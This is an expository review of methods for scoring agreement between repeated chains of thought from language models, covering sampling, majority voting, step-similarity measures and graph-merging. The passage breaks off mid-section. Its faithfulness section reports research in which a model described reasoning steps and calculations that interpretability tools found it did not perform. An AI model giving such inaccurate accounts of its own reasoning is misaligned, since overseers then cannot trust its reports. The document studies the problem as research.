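# Agreement Between Repeated Chains of Thought as Evidence of Coherent or Fragmented Reasoning

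## What repeated samples of a model's reasoning can show

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When asked a question that requires reasoning, most current models write intermediate steps before they answer. Researchers call that text a chain of thought, or a trace. If the same model is asked the same question again, the trace will usually differ, sometimes by a few words and sometimes in its whole approach, and occasionally the answer will differ too. A sample is one trace together with its answer.

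Comparing samples is easy because it requires no answer key or access to the model's internals. Its oldest use is to find the answer most likely to be right. A more ambitious use is to judge whether the reasoning is coherent or fragmented. Samples that follow the same route, or a few stable routes, are taken as evidence of coherent reasoning, while samples that share few steps and form no stable route are taken as evidence of fragmented reasoning. Whether that inference holds depends on which parts of the samples agree.

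### Three answers to one word problem

Suppose a school keeps 90 chairs in a storeroom. Staff set out 4 rows of 12 in the hall and lend 15 chairs to a neighbouring school. How many chairs are left in the storeroom? Here are three invented traces.

| | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 4 × 12 = 48 chairs in the hall | 4 × 12 = 48 chairs in the hall | 4 × 12 = 48 chairs in the hall |
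| Step 2 | 90 − 48 = 42 left after the hall | 48 + 15 = 63 chairs gone in all | 90 − 48 = 42 left after the hall |
| Step 3 | 42 − 15 = 27 | 90 − 63 = 27 | 42 + 15 = 57 |
| Answer | 27 | 27 | 57 |

Traces A and B are correct. Trace C is wrong because it adds the lent chairs back instead of subtracting them. But C matches A until its last line, while B diverges from A at step 2. Anyone counting shared intermediate results would therefore judge C to be closer to A than B is.

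### Why the same prompt gives different traces

A model writes a trace one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. From all the text so far it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in a fixed vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and starts again. With $z_i$ as the score of token $i$, the probability of drawing it is

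$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature, a number that the user or developer sets. A low temperature concentrates probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through a toy vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below adds the chance that two independent draws pick the same token, which is the sum of the squared probabilities.

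| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Two draws match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 0.47 |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 0.32 |

The model's scores are the same in every row, but the agreement falls by more than half. Any figure for agreement between samples therefore describes a model at particular settings. Besides temperature, those settings usually include top-k, which keeps only the k most probable tokens, and top-p, which keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For the Qwen3 models in their reasoning mode, *DoubtLess* (2026) lists the recommended values as temperature 0.6, top-k 20 and top-p 0.95.

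Each token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores, so one different draw can change everything after it. Traces A and B may diverge at a single token, where one begins its second line with "90" and the other with "48". Even traces that don't diverge in this way rarely have identical wording. If two samples had a 99% chance of matching at each token, they would match throughout a 200-token trace only about 13% of the time. Researchers who compare traces therefore look for matching claims and ignore differences in phrasing.

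At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, a method known as greedy decoding. In principle this yields one fixed trace, but servers process several users' requests together, and the batch size can alter how the hardware rounds its sums. A tiny rounding difference can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports results for greedy decoding under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. For one small reasoning model running in a common 16-bit number format, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition varied with a standard deviation of up to 9%. In a 32-bit format, the variation almost disappeared. Some disagreement between traces therefore comes from the hardware and software that run the model.

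### Majority voting

Early work with chains of thought used greedy decoding and a single trace. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed drawing many samples instead, discarding the traces, and returning the most frequent answer. For answers $a_1, \dots, a_m$ the rule is

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

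where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ counts 1 for each sample that gives answer $a$. They named the method self-consistency; "majority voting" describes it better. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, it raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. The weaker LaMDA-137B went from 17.1% to 27.7%, and the much smaller UL2-20B only from 4.1% to 7.3%. GSM8K now leaves far less to gain: Lai, Zhang and Nissim (2025), in *Multidimensional Consistency Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, measured 94.6% for the open model Qwen2.5-72B from a single greedy trace.

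The method relies on Wang and colleagues' hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning, even when they vary, tend to reach the same answer more often than incorrect ones do. The chair problem has one right answer, but a model might reach many wrong ones, for example by adding the loan (57), forgetting it (42), or subtracting one row instead of four (63). If a model gives the right answer in 40% of samples and each of several wrong answers in 10%, a vote among 40 samples will nearly always produce the right answer.

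But a model can also make the same error repeatedly. If the word "lend" reliably leads it to add, then 57 might appear in half of the samples and 27 in 40% of them. Taking more samples would then make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote, because voting selects the answer the model gives most often. On GSM8K, the most common answer was right often enough for its share of the samples to correlate strongly with accuracy, and Wang and colleagues suggested using a low share as a sign that the model is unsure.

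In one of their side experiments, weighting each vote by the model's probability for the whole sample, adjusted for length, brought no improvement (74.1% against 74.4% for the plain count). The model assigned its samples about equal probabilities, so these did little to separate good traces from bad. In another experiment, voting worked less well over traces from beam search, which keeps only the most probable continuations and so produces less variety. The gain came from different lines of reasoning that reached the same answer. A method that rewards traces for resembling each other starts from nearly the opposite intuition.

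### Four properties that go by the name of consistency

Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) found in their review that "consistency" has no settled meaning in this literature, and some of its definitions contradict each other. Four properties in particular need separate names.

Answer agreement is how often repeated samples give the same final answer. Lai and colleagues measure it as the share of a question's solutions that give the most frequent answer, averaged over all questions. They call this "reasoning consistency", although the formula uses only the final answers. For the three chair traces the value is 2/3, and with three samples it cannot fall below 1/3.

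Step agreement is the degree to which repeated samples contain the same intermediate claims, whatever their wording. All three chair traces include the claim that 48 chairs are in the hall, two include the claim that 42 are left after that, and one includes the claim that 63 are gone. A step's attestation is the share of traces that include it, so these steps have attestations of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. A count of votes for each final answer leaves out this information. In *Reasoning Consensus*, Parulekar, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue that independent traces that agree on the steps behind an answer are stronger evidence for it than traces that agree only on the answer. In their experiments, traces from a single model shared 36.9% of their steps, and traces from a mix of four models shared 28.5%. Such figures depend on the rule for deciding when two steps match, and researchers have proposed several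 scores for this.

Logical coherence is a property of a single trace, so it can be judged from one sample. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, call a step coherent if earlier steps supply what it needs. A trace fails this test if it adds 42 to something without showing where the 42 came from. Trace C is coherent by this definition because every number in it has a source. It does contain an invalid inference, but they treat validity separately. Other authors use "coherence" to mean freedom from contradiction, and some also call this self-consistency. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) use the term this way in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks*. They found that even strong models of the time, including DeepSeek-R1, were not fully free of contradictions on tasks as simple as comparing points on a line.

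A model may change its answer when a question is reworded but keeps its meaning. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models carefully checked paraphrases of questions from four benchmarks, with random sampling switched off. Overall accuracy typically changed by no more than five points, but answers to up to 23% of questions switched between right and wrong, and up to 47% of the paraphrase sets drew conflicting answers. With sampling off, a model that always gives the same answer to one wording would have perfect answer agreement, but these results show that such agreement is weak evidence of how it would answer another wording.

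A high score on one kind of consistency does not imply a high score on the others. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), which divides the field somewhat differently, also warns that a model can be highly consistent in one category and unstable in another.

### Correctness and faithfulness

Neither answer agreement nor step agreement establishes whether the reasoning is correct or faithful. Correctness is whether the final answer, or a given step, is right. Faithfulness is the degree to which a written trace reflects the process that produced the answer. As Lee and Hockenmaier point out, many authors call a text "faithful" if it fits the question and its own earlier steps, but that is closer to correctness.

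A model's explanations can agree across samples without being faithful to the computation that produced its answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic examined the internal computation of their model Claude as it added 36 and 59. Claude used two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the total and the other working out its last digit exactly. It correctly answered 95, but when asked how it got there, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. That method is valid and also gives 95, but it was not the one the researchers found Claude using. If asked forty times, Claude would probably describe carrying the 1 every time, so its explanations would have near-perfect step agreement and no faithfulness.

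Claude gave that account after the answer, so it is not strictly a chain of thought. Anthropic also reports a case in which Claude's chain of thought described a calculation that the researchers could not find. When Claude had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had run a calculation, but the researchers' tools found no evidence of one. For the square root of 0.64, they did find the intermediate step that Claude's text described. A chain of thought can also be faithful and wrong, as trace C would be if the model really did add the 15.

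A model's answer and its steps can also differ in correctness. Lee and Hockenmaier cite a benchmark in which invalid traces with correct answers reached 51.8% on olympiad-level problems. We can therefore learn little from a correct answer about how the model reached it. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring AI Reasoning* that evaluators should judge the validity and faithfulness of traces directly.

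### Three readings of "coherent"

People who call a model's reasoning coherent based on repeated samples may mean that the samples follow the same steps, reach the same conclusion, or all come from one underlying process.

Repeated samples can show whether the written routes match, given a rule for matching steps and enough samples; three are too few. If 40 samples of the chair problem split into 20 that follow trace A's route and 20 that follow trace B's, the average similarity between two traces would be modest, but the model would have two stable routes rather than fragmented reasoning. If all 40 samples had different sets of intermediate results, that would suggest fragmentation.

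It is easier still to check whether the conclusions match. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) uses coherence in this sense and defines error-incoherence as the fraction of a model's error that comes from variance between samples. The rest of the error is constant bias. A model that always gave the same wrong answer, say 57, would have an error-incoherence of zero and be wholly coherent by this measure, whether its traces were word-for-word copies or had nothing in common.

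Samples cannot establish in the same direct way that one process lies behind them. This is trivially true in the sense that every sample comes from the same network with the same weights. Hydari and Iqbal caution that varied traces do not show that the network picks among reasoning paths at random, because in a standard model the randomness enters when the software draws a token. A more substantial claim is that one method, or one understanding of the problem, guides all the samples. Traces A and B could both stem from an understanding that what remains is the total minus whatever has gone, written out in two orders. They could equally stem from two solution patterns that the model learned separately in training, since the three lines of arithmetic would look the same in either case.

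Telling these apart requires other evidence, such as the effect of changing the model's internal representations. Anthropic's researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When they replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento, which is good evidence that the model was identifying the state as an intermediate step. In 2025, such analysis took a few hours of human effort for prompts of only tens of words.

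## Scoring how similar two chains are

Most published rules for deciding when two traces share a step are pipelines that split each trace into steps, put numbers and names into a standard form, compare the steps, align the two sequences, and average the results over pairs of traces. The choices at each stage affect the final score, sometimes more than a real difference in the reasoning would.

### Cutting traces into steps

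The usual rule for dividing a chain into steps is crude. According to *Reasoning Jury* (2026), the vast majority of work puts a boundary at every double line break. *Reasoning Jury* also requires the text before the break to end like a sentence, which helps keep algebra and computer code in one piece. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) splits at full stops. *Learning from Contrasts* (2026) defines a step as a move that changes the state of the problem, but in practice it also relies on line breaks and numbering. It never splits inside a mathematical expression, and it caps a step at 256 tokens.

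A language model could instead split the chains by meaning, but *Reasoning Jury* points out that the model's splits differ from one run to the next and that it may alter the text. Some of the variation measured between samples would then come from the splitting.

Sun, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Reasons*, avoid the problem by telling the model to begin each step with a numbered header. In every language, their software found steps in at least 99.8% of the traces they checked. But the instruction also influences how finely the model divides its reasoning. Ju, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Path Divergence*, work with much longer traces and have a language model condense each one into a short list of step summaries. This removes digressions, but the comparison depends on what is left in the summaries.

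The next stage is to standardise the claims. "90 − 48 = 42" and "forty-two chairs remain" make the same claim about the storeroom, and two algebra traces may use x and n for the same unknown. Shukla, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models*, standardise numbers, units and variable names, and test numerical claims for symbolic equivalence where they can. Their proposed Reasoning-Answer Faithfulness Score combines several measures for mathematical traces. They have planned a study to test it but have not reported results, so for now its value lies in its precise definitions.

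### Comparing two steps

The simplest comparison is word overlap. A common version, the Jaccard index, divides the number of distinct words two texts share by the number that appear in either. In the chair problem, trace A ends with "42 − 15 = 27" and trace C with "42 + 15 = 57". These lines share three of seven distinct symbols, so their overlap is 0.43. "Taking away the loan leaves twenty-seven" correctly restates A's line, but its overlap with that line is 0.

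This is a general problem. Frias (2026) explains in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* that people can reverse a statement by changing a word or two, but replace most of the words when they restate it. In Frias's test material, reversals had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while faithful rewrites averaged about 0.06.

BERTScore counts synonyms as near matches. A small language model turns each token into a list of numbers that reflects its context, and then BERTScore matches each token with the most similar one in the other text. Şenol and colleagues used it to compare three samples per question from seven models, whose average scores fell between 0.82 and 0.93. Pairs of answers from the same models matched between 49% and 78% of the time. They conclude that the content of the traces is more stable than the answers, but the two scales aren't comparable. They left out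 the usual correction for the score that randomly paired sentences would get, and without that correction even unrelated English sentences can score high.

An embedding represents a whole sentence or document as one list of numbers, or vector. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Many paraphrases have similar embeddings, but contradictory claims can too. Frias reports a cosine of 0.96 between an instruction to withhold a study drug from patients with chest tightness and one to administer it. In *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

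The vectors sometimes do contain this information. When Frias compared reversals and paraphrases with equal word overlap, the best two of nine embedding set-ups ranked the paraphrase as closer about 79–90% of the time. The test was small, with ten pairs in each category, but it suggests that the stronger embeddings capture a reversal, and that in ordinary text the effect of wording outweighs it.

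Embedding an entire trace as one vector makes the problem worse. Sun and colleagues gave six models the same questions in seven languages, kept only traces with correct answers, and compared a whole-trace cosine with a score built from individual steps. Of the pairs in the top quarter by whole-trace cosine, 52–67% were outside the top quarter by step similarity. If the two rankings were unrelated, the figure would be 75%. Bilingual readers then judged whether the two traces in a pair followed the same reasoning, for 60 pairs in each of two language combinations. Their ratings correlated with step similarity (0.37 and 0.44) but not with the whole-trace cosine (−0.07 and 0.03). All the traces they judged came from one model, and the readers agreed with each other only moderately.

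Ju and colleagues ran a different test on 100 mathematics problems. Each method picked the two most different solutions from a pool, and a language model judged whether they used different strategies. Whole-text embeddings succeeded for 40% of problems, embeddings of the summaries for 48%, step-by-step comparison for 53%, and random choice for 27%. Summarising therefore contributed at least as much to the improvement as matching steps did. The standard of judgement is also uncertain, because another model had found only one strategy among all the solutions for 58% of the wider pool of problems, which is hard to reconcile with a 53% success rate.

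Whole-trace embeddings can still make coarser distinctions. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (2025) reports that a language model's judgments of whether two traces took the same mathematical approach agreed with the cosine ranking for 83.9% of pairs. But those pairs came only from the most similar and least similar thirds, so the test left out the hard cases in the middle.

Entailment is a stricter test. A classifier estimates the probability that one claim follows from another. Shukla and colleagues run it in both directions and define the distance between claims $c$ and $c'$ as

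$$d_c(c,c') = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left[p(c \Rightarrow c') + p(c' \Rightarrow c)\right]$$

Both directions of entailment matter because "27 chairs are left" implies "more than 20 chairs are left", but the reverse does not hold. With an ideal classifier, that pair would have a distance of 0.5, and true paraphrases would have a distance of 0. Contradictory claims and unrelated claims would both have a distance of 1 because, in either case, neither claim entails the other. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (2025) therefore uses the probability of contradiction directly.

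Real classifiers are less dependable. Frias tried one as a replacement for cosine, and it scored 0.83 on the original test material but 0.53 on material written separately, where 0.5 is chance. Those texts were instructions, not mathematics, and other classifiers may do better. Still, a classifier that works on one collection of traces needs to be tested again on any new collection.

Another approach compares only the type of each step and ignores its content. In *M3CoTBench*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) label the steps of medical traces with categories such as "feature" or "diagnosis". They then find the longest common subsequence and divide its length by that of the longer trace. This subsequence is the longest list of labels that occurs in both traces in the same order. Labelled by operation, trace A is multiply, subtract, subtract; B is multiply, add, subtract; and C is multiply,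 subtract, add. Every pair scores 2/3, so the wrong trace doesn't stand out.

The measure also depends on how much the model writes down. GPT-5 scored 65%, the lowest of 18 models, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to its tendency to omit intermediate steps. They compared traces for different questions of the same kind, so their figures reflect how a model usually presents its reasoning more than how well its traces for a single question agree.

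### Lining up the sequences

Once every step in one trace has a similarity $a_{ij}$ to every step in the other, the steps have to be paired. Sun and colleagues let each step take its best match, even if another step has already taken it. For traces with $m$ and $n$ steps they compute

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j a_{ij}, \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i a_{ij}, \qquad S = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

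Here $P$ is how well the second trace covers the first, $R$ is how well the first covers the second, and $S$ is low if either is low. $S$ ignores order, so a separate score measures it, from 1 when matched steps come in the same order to −1 when the order is reversed. The scores were checked by altering a Chinese translation of one English trace about whether Aristotle could have used a laptop.

| Chinese version | Whole-trace cosine | Step similarity $S$ | Order score |
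|---|---|---|---|
| Direct translation | 0.851 | 0.827 | 0.960 |
| Steps in reverse order | 0.834 | 0.857 | −0.964 |
| Some steps merged | 0.826 | 0.723 | 0.891 |
| One step removed | 0.848 | 0.746 | 0.884 |
| Dates replaced by general claims | 0.779 | 0.366 | 0.643 |
| Unrelated reasoning, same answer | 0.346 | 0.035 | 0.495 |

The whole-trace cosine barely changes when a step is missing, while step similarity falls. But step similarity falls further when steps are merged, even though merging loses no content. The order score of 0.495 for unrelated reasoning means little, because there were almost no real matches to put in order.

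Ju and colleagues match only from the shorter trace to the longer. A brief solution therefore counts as close to a more detailed version of it, which suits their aim of finding different strategies. But this matching ignores anything extra in the longer trace, including mistakes.

Shukla and colleagues instead require the matches to keep their order. Each unmatched claim adds 1, each matched pair adds its distance $d_c$, and the smallest possible total is divided by the length of the longer trace. Under ideal entailment, traces A and B agree on the 48 chairs in the hall and the 27 left over but differ in the middle, while A and C agree on their first two steps and differ in the last. Both pairs have a distance of 1/3, so the score treats a valid alternative step and an error as equally large differences. It also penalises harmless reordering, because two independent facts stated in opposite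 orders count as two mismatches.

Smith–Waterman alignment, a method borrowed from DNA and protein sequence comparison, finds the best-matching stretch of two chains and ignores the rest. *The Shape of Reasoning* (2025) uses it to compare model traces with reference solutions to competition problems. The paper also reports the share of reference steps the match covers, since a short stretch can match perfectly while the rest has nothing in common.

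### From pairs to one score

Shukla and colleagues draw $K$ samples, 16 by default, and keep the agreement of the answers separate from that of the traces. Let $p(a)$ be the share of samples that give answer $a$, and $\mathcal{A}$ the set of distinct answers. Answer consensus is

$$C_A = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log \max(2, |\mathcal{A}|)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} p(a)\log p(a)$$

$H$ is entropy, which measures how evenly the votes are spread. Consensus is 1 when all samples agree and 0 when the votes split equally.

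Between those ends, the consensus score is lower than the majority's share of the vote. If four of five samples give one answer and the fifth gives another, the entropy is 0.500, and the maximum for two answers is 0.693. Consensus is therefore 1 − 0.500/0.693, or 0.28, although 80% of the samples agree. The three chair traces split two to one, so their consensus is only 0.08.

If $\mathcal{A}$ contains only the answers that appeared, the formula can also give a higher score to samples that disagree more. A vote of eight to two gives 0.28, while a vote of eight to one to one gives 0.42, because the third answer raises the maximum entropy.

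Conditional stability compares the traces themselves, using only those that reached the most common answer $\hat{a}$. If that group has $N$ traces and $d(R_i,R_j)$ is the distance between two of them, then

$$D_R = 1 - \bar{d}, \qquad \bar{d} = \frac{\sum_{i<j} d(R_i,R_j)}{N(N-1)/2}$$

Here $\bar{d}$ is the mean distance over all pairs. For the chair problem only A and B qualify, so stability is 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. This restriction stops disagreement about the answer from counting twice. It also shows whether traces with the same answer share the same reasoning, which they often don't.

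Comparing every pair among 16 traces takes 120 comparisons. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* reduces this number by choosing one main trace and comparing only that trace with the other samples, giving more weight to the steps that matter most for its answer. The score then depends on which trace is chosen. If 12 samples follow one route and 4 follow another, a main trace from the smaller group will make the model look much less stable than one from the larger group.

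### Two coherent routes or scatter

A more basic limitation of averaging over pairs is that the mean can't separate coherent reasoning from fragmented reasoning. Suppose four traces reach the same answer by two routes, with two traces on each. The distance is 0.1 between traces on the same route and 0.7 between traces on different routes. Two of the six pairs are at 0.1 and four are at 0.7, so the mean distance is (0.2 + 2.8)/6 = 0.5. Four other traces that are all 0.5 apart have the same mean distance. Conditional stability is therefore 0.5 in both cases, although only the first set shows stable routes.

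Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that two distinct proofs can support one answer, but their composite score would still penalise a model for producing both. The score is a weighted geometric mean of four components, including stability, scaled to 100. With equal weights and the other three components at 0.9, lowering stability from 0.9 to 0.5 reduces the score from 90 to 78.

Ju and colleagues noticed that clusters of identical solutions lower the mean distance, so they compute each solution's average distance from the others and take the largest. This works well for a single outlier. If nine traces are identical and a tenth is 0.7 away from them, the overall mean is only 0.14, while the largest average is 0.7. But the measure can't distinguish the two-route example from the scattered set, because every trace in both has an average distance of 0.5.

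The distances themselves do distinguish the two sets. The distance from each trace to its nearest neighbour is 0.1 in the two-route set and 0.5 in the scattered set. One could also link all traces closer than some threshold, then gradually raise the threshold. The two-route traces form two groups at 0.1 that merge at 0.7, while the scattered traces stay separate until 0.5 and then all join at once.

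*PLDiv* (2026) bases a diversity measure on a persistence landscape, a mathematical summary of how such structure appears and disappears as the threshold rises. It also describes a useful test for any measure of this kind. The test takes 90 pairs of different solutions, mostly to olympiad problems, and replaces a growing share of one solution's steps with paraphrases of the other's. A good measure should reflect that the two solutions are becoming the same. The structural measures all use the same table of distances and differ only in how they summarise it. Another option is to merge the traces into one graph, in which separate routes appear as separate paths.

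### What moves the score

The number of samples limits what any summary can show. If a model follows each of two routes half the time, with the same distances as before, its long-run mean distance is 0.4. Three samples all follow the same route a quarter of the time, which gives a mean of 0.1. Otherwise they split two to one, which gives 0.5, so three samples never produce the true value. With 16 samples, the chance of missing one of the routes is about 1 in 33,000, but the chance of missing a route that the model takes only 5% of the time is still 44%. Şenol and colleagues chose three samples to limit cost and say that this is enough to detect substantial instability but not to measure it finely. Conditional stability needs more samples because it excludes traces with minority answers.

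Long traces cause problems for both embeddings and best-match scores. Some embedding models accept only a limited amount of text. Sun and colleagues embed steps with a model that stops at 256 tokens, but many of their traces exceed 1,000, so they had to use a different model for whole traces. A single reversed claim also has less influence on the vector of a longer passage, and *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) found that negations became harder to detect as sentences grew longer. With best-match scores, a longer trace offers more chances of an accidental match. If an unrelated step has a 5% chance of looking like a match, a step compared with ten of them will find a false match about 40% of the time, and one compared with forty will find one about 87% of the time.

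Step boundaries matter a lot for individual pairs, as the merged steps in the Aristotle test showed, but seem to matter less on average. When Sun and colleagues kept only pairs with equal numbers of steps, mean step similarity rose by no more than 0.023.

Temperature also differs between studies, and it affects how often samples match. Şenol and colleagues sampled at 0.7 and Jiang and colleagues at 0.1, while Sun and colleagues used greedy decoding and varied the language of the question instead. Because of these differences, their stability figures can't be compared directly.

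A score also needs a baseline, which for answers is agreement by chance. Şenol and colleagues found that pairs of GPT-4o-mini's answers matched 53% of the time on yes/no questions and 57% on grade-school arithmetic. Two random guesses match half the time on a yes/no question, but two random numbers almost never match. On a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the yes/no figure is only 0.06.

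Baselines can also reveal measurement errors. The same paper reports agreement of 0.287 for LLaMA-3.1-70B on the yes/no questions and says that the model often changed its judgement. But at least two of any three yes/no answers must match, so agreement can't fall below 1/3. Some responses must have been counted as mismatches for another reason, most likely because the software found no clear yes or no.

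For steps, Sun and colleagues estimate both ends of the scale. The floor is the average cosine between sentences from traces about different questions, and the ceiling is the 90th percentile of the cosine between a sentence and its own translation. They rescale each raw cosine $c$ as

$$\tilde{c} = \frac{c - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

and cut off anything below 0 or above 1. For one model the floor ranged from 0.16 to 0.38 depending on the languages and the set of questions, so a raw cosine of 0.35 could indicate some similarity or none. Even after rescaling, the absolute scores shifted when they changed the embedding model, while their finding about rankings held. They therefore compare scores only within one embedding model.

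That floor is too low when all the traces answer the same question, because any two attempts at the chair problem will mention chairs, 90 and 48, whatever their logic. A more demanding baseline would use traces of the same problem that follow a known different route or contain a planted error, with reworded copies of a single trace as the ceiling. If trace A scores no closer to a reworded copy of itself than to trace C, a high score shows only that the traces concern the same problem.

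## Merging many chains into one graph of steps

A merged graph shows the separate routes that traces take, which an average over pairs of traces hides. Each distinct claim becomes one node, however many traces contain it, and arrows run from each claim to the claims that depend on it. In the chair problem, traces A, B and C all pass through the node for 48 chairs in the hall. B then splits from A and C, but A and B meet again at the node for 27.

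### From twelve traces to one graph

Parulekar and colleagues' method, Reasoning Consensus, begins with twelve traces per question, three from each of four fairly small open models. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, rewrites each trace as a graph. It labels every step as a plan, a fact, an inference or the conclusion, and lists the step's premise set, which is the earlier steps that jointly support it. In trace A, the premise set for "27 chairs are left" consists of "42 are left after the hall" and "the school lends 15".

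The next stage merges equivalent steps from different traces. The software embeds every step and joins two groups of steps if the average cosine similarity between their members is at least 0.55. Using the average helps keep unrelated claims out of the same node. If a single similar pair were enough to join two groups, "42 chairs are left" could join "42 chairs are in the storeroom", which could join "90 chairs are in the storeroom". Steps that differ only in their numbers also tend to have similar embeddings, so a language model checks each group and splits it where the claims differ. In one run, leaving out this check lowered accuracy from 69.9% to 67.5%. People who reviewed a sample of the decisions agreed with 98% of those that kept steps apart but only 83% of the merges.

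If two traces reach the same step from the same premises, they share an arrow. If they reach it from different premises, the graph keeps both premise sets. A and B reach 27 from different premises, so they share one node with two premise sets leading to it.

Each node then receives a weight. For a fact, the weight is its attestation $\alpha(c)$, the share of traces that state it. For any other step $c$, the weight also depends on its premises:

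$$W(c) = \alpha(c)\,\max_{P \to c}\,\phi(P), \qquad \phi(P) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} W(p)$$

Here $\phi(P)$, the strength of a premise set, is the average weight of the steps in it. Suppose a step appears in 8 of 12 traces and has two premise sets, with strengths 0.5 and 0.3. Its weight is 8/12 × 0.5, or about 0.33, because only the stronger premise set counts.

The method calculates weights from the facts through to the answers and returns the answer with the highest weight. A reader can also trace each answer back through the strongest premise set at each step to get a short argument for it, then compare the arguments for two rival answers to find the step where they differ.

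### What the weights reward

The formula gives these weights for the chair problem, if all three traces count as stating the facts in the question.

| Step | Attestation | Strength of best premise set | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 chairs in the hall | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 42 left after the hall | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 63 gone in all | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 27 left | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 57 left | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.28 |

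The wrong answer, 57, has premises as strong as those of 27, because the mistake in trace C comes after two sound steps. The two final steps differ in support only by the number of traces that contain them, and their weights have the same two-to-one ratio as the votes.

The formula also lowers the weight of an answer when traces reach it by different routes. If twelve traces all follow route A to 27, the final step has a weight of 1. If six follow A and six follow B, each route's intermediate result appears in only half of the traces, and the weight falls to 0.75. Yet the second case is arguably better evidence for 27, because it includes an independent check on the arithmetic.

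### Accuracy, ties and cost

Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on 1,619 questions from seven benchmarks in law, science, medicine, logic, and reasoning about stories. It averaged 69.4% over three runs, against 69.0% for majority voting on the same traces. Two methods in which models read and respond to each other's answers scored 69.5% and 70.3%.

Counting each run of each question separately gives 4,857 cases. Reasoning Consensus was right and voting wrong in 110 of them, and the reverse was true in 91. The table groups the cases by the most frequent answer's lead over the runner-up, as a share of all votes.

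| Lead of the top answer | Share of cases | Majority voting | Reasoning Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | 5.3% | 40.9% | 49.4% |
| Under 25 points | 13.6% | 49.6% | 49.9% |
| 25 to under 50 points | 16.9% | 55.0% | 54.5% |
| 50 to under 100 points | 40.2% | 74.3% | 74.2% |
| Unanimous | 24.0% | 87.4% | 87.4% |

Using the steps raised accuracy on tied votes by 8.6 points (95% interval 0.4 to 16.9). That is about 22 extra correct answers, more than the overall net gain of 19. Majority voting picks at random in a tie, so any signal correlated with the correct answer would beat it. Outside ties, the steps made almost no difference to accuracy.

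Results also varied by subject. On law, science and medicine, Reasoning Consensus was right and voting wrong in 58 cases, while the reverse was true in 33 (p = 0.011). Correct traces on such questions tend to use the same facts and rules. On the story benchmarks, where correct traces overlapped less, Reasoning Consensus brought no gain. It did worst on logic questions whose correct answer was "uncertain", perhaps because there are many ways to argue for uncertainty.

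The comparison most relevant to repeated samples used twelve traces from one model at a time, for four models. Only Reasoning Consensus was correct in 101 cases, and only majority voting was correct in 72 (p = 0.03). Each model was tested on all 1,619 questions, so the net gain of 29 is less than half a percentage point. The result comes from one run, and the significance test assumes that the four models' results on the same question are independent.

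The method used 65,071 tokens per question, 4.1 times as many as voting with twelve traces. The same number of tokens would have covered voting with about 50 traces. Extra traces also make ties rarer, as the share of tied votes fell from 13.5% with four traces to 5.4% with twelve.

Extracting the graphs uses about half of the tokens, and accuracy depends on which model does it. With an 8-billion-parameter extractor, accuracy fell to 68.3%, below the 68.9% for voting in the same run. Parulekar and colleagues attribute this to extraction errors. Another possible explanation is that the larger model adds some knowledge of its own when identifying which steps support which. Annotators judged 64% of sampled steps fully grounded in the original trace and 32% partly grounded, so that explanation can't be ruled out.

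### Are shared steps stronger evidence than shared answers?

Parulekar and colleagues' accuracy results only slightly support their claim that shared steps are the stronger evidence. Two of their other measurements test the claim more directly.

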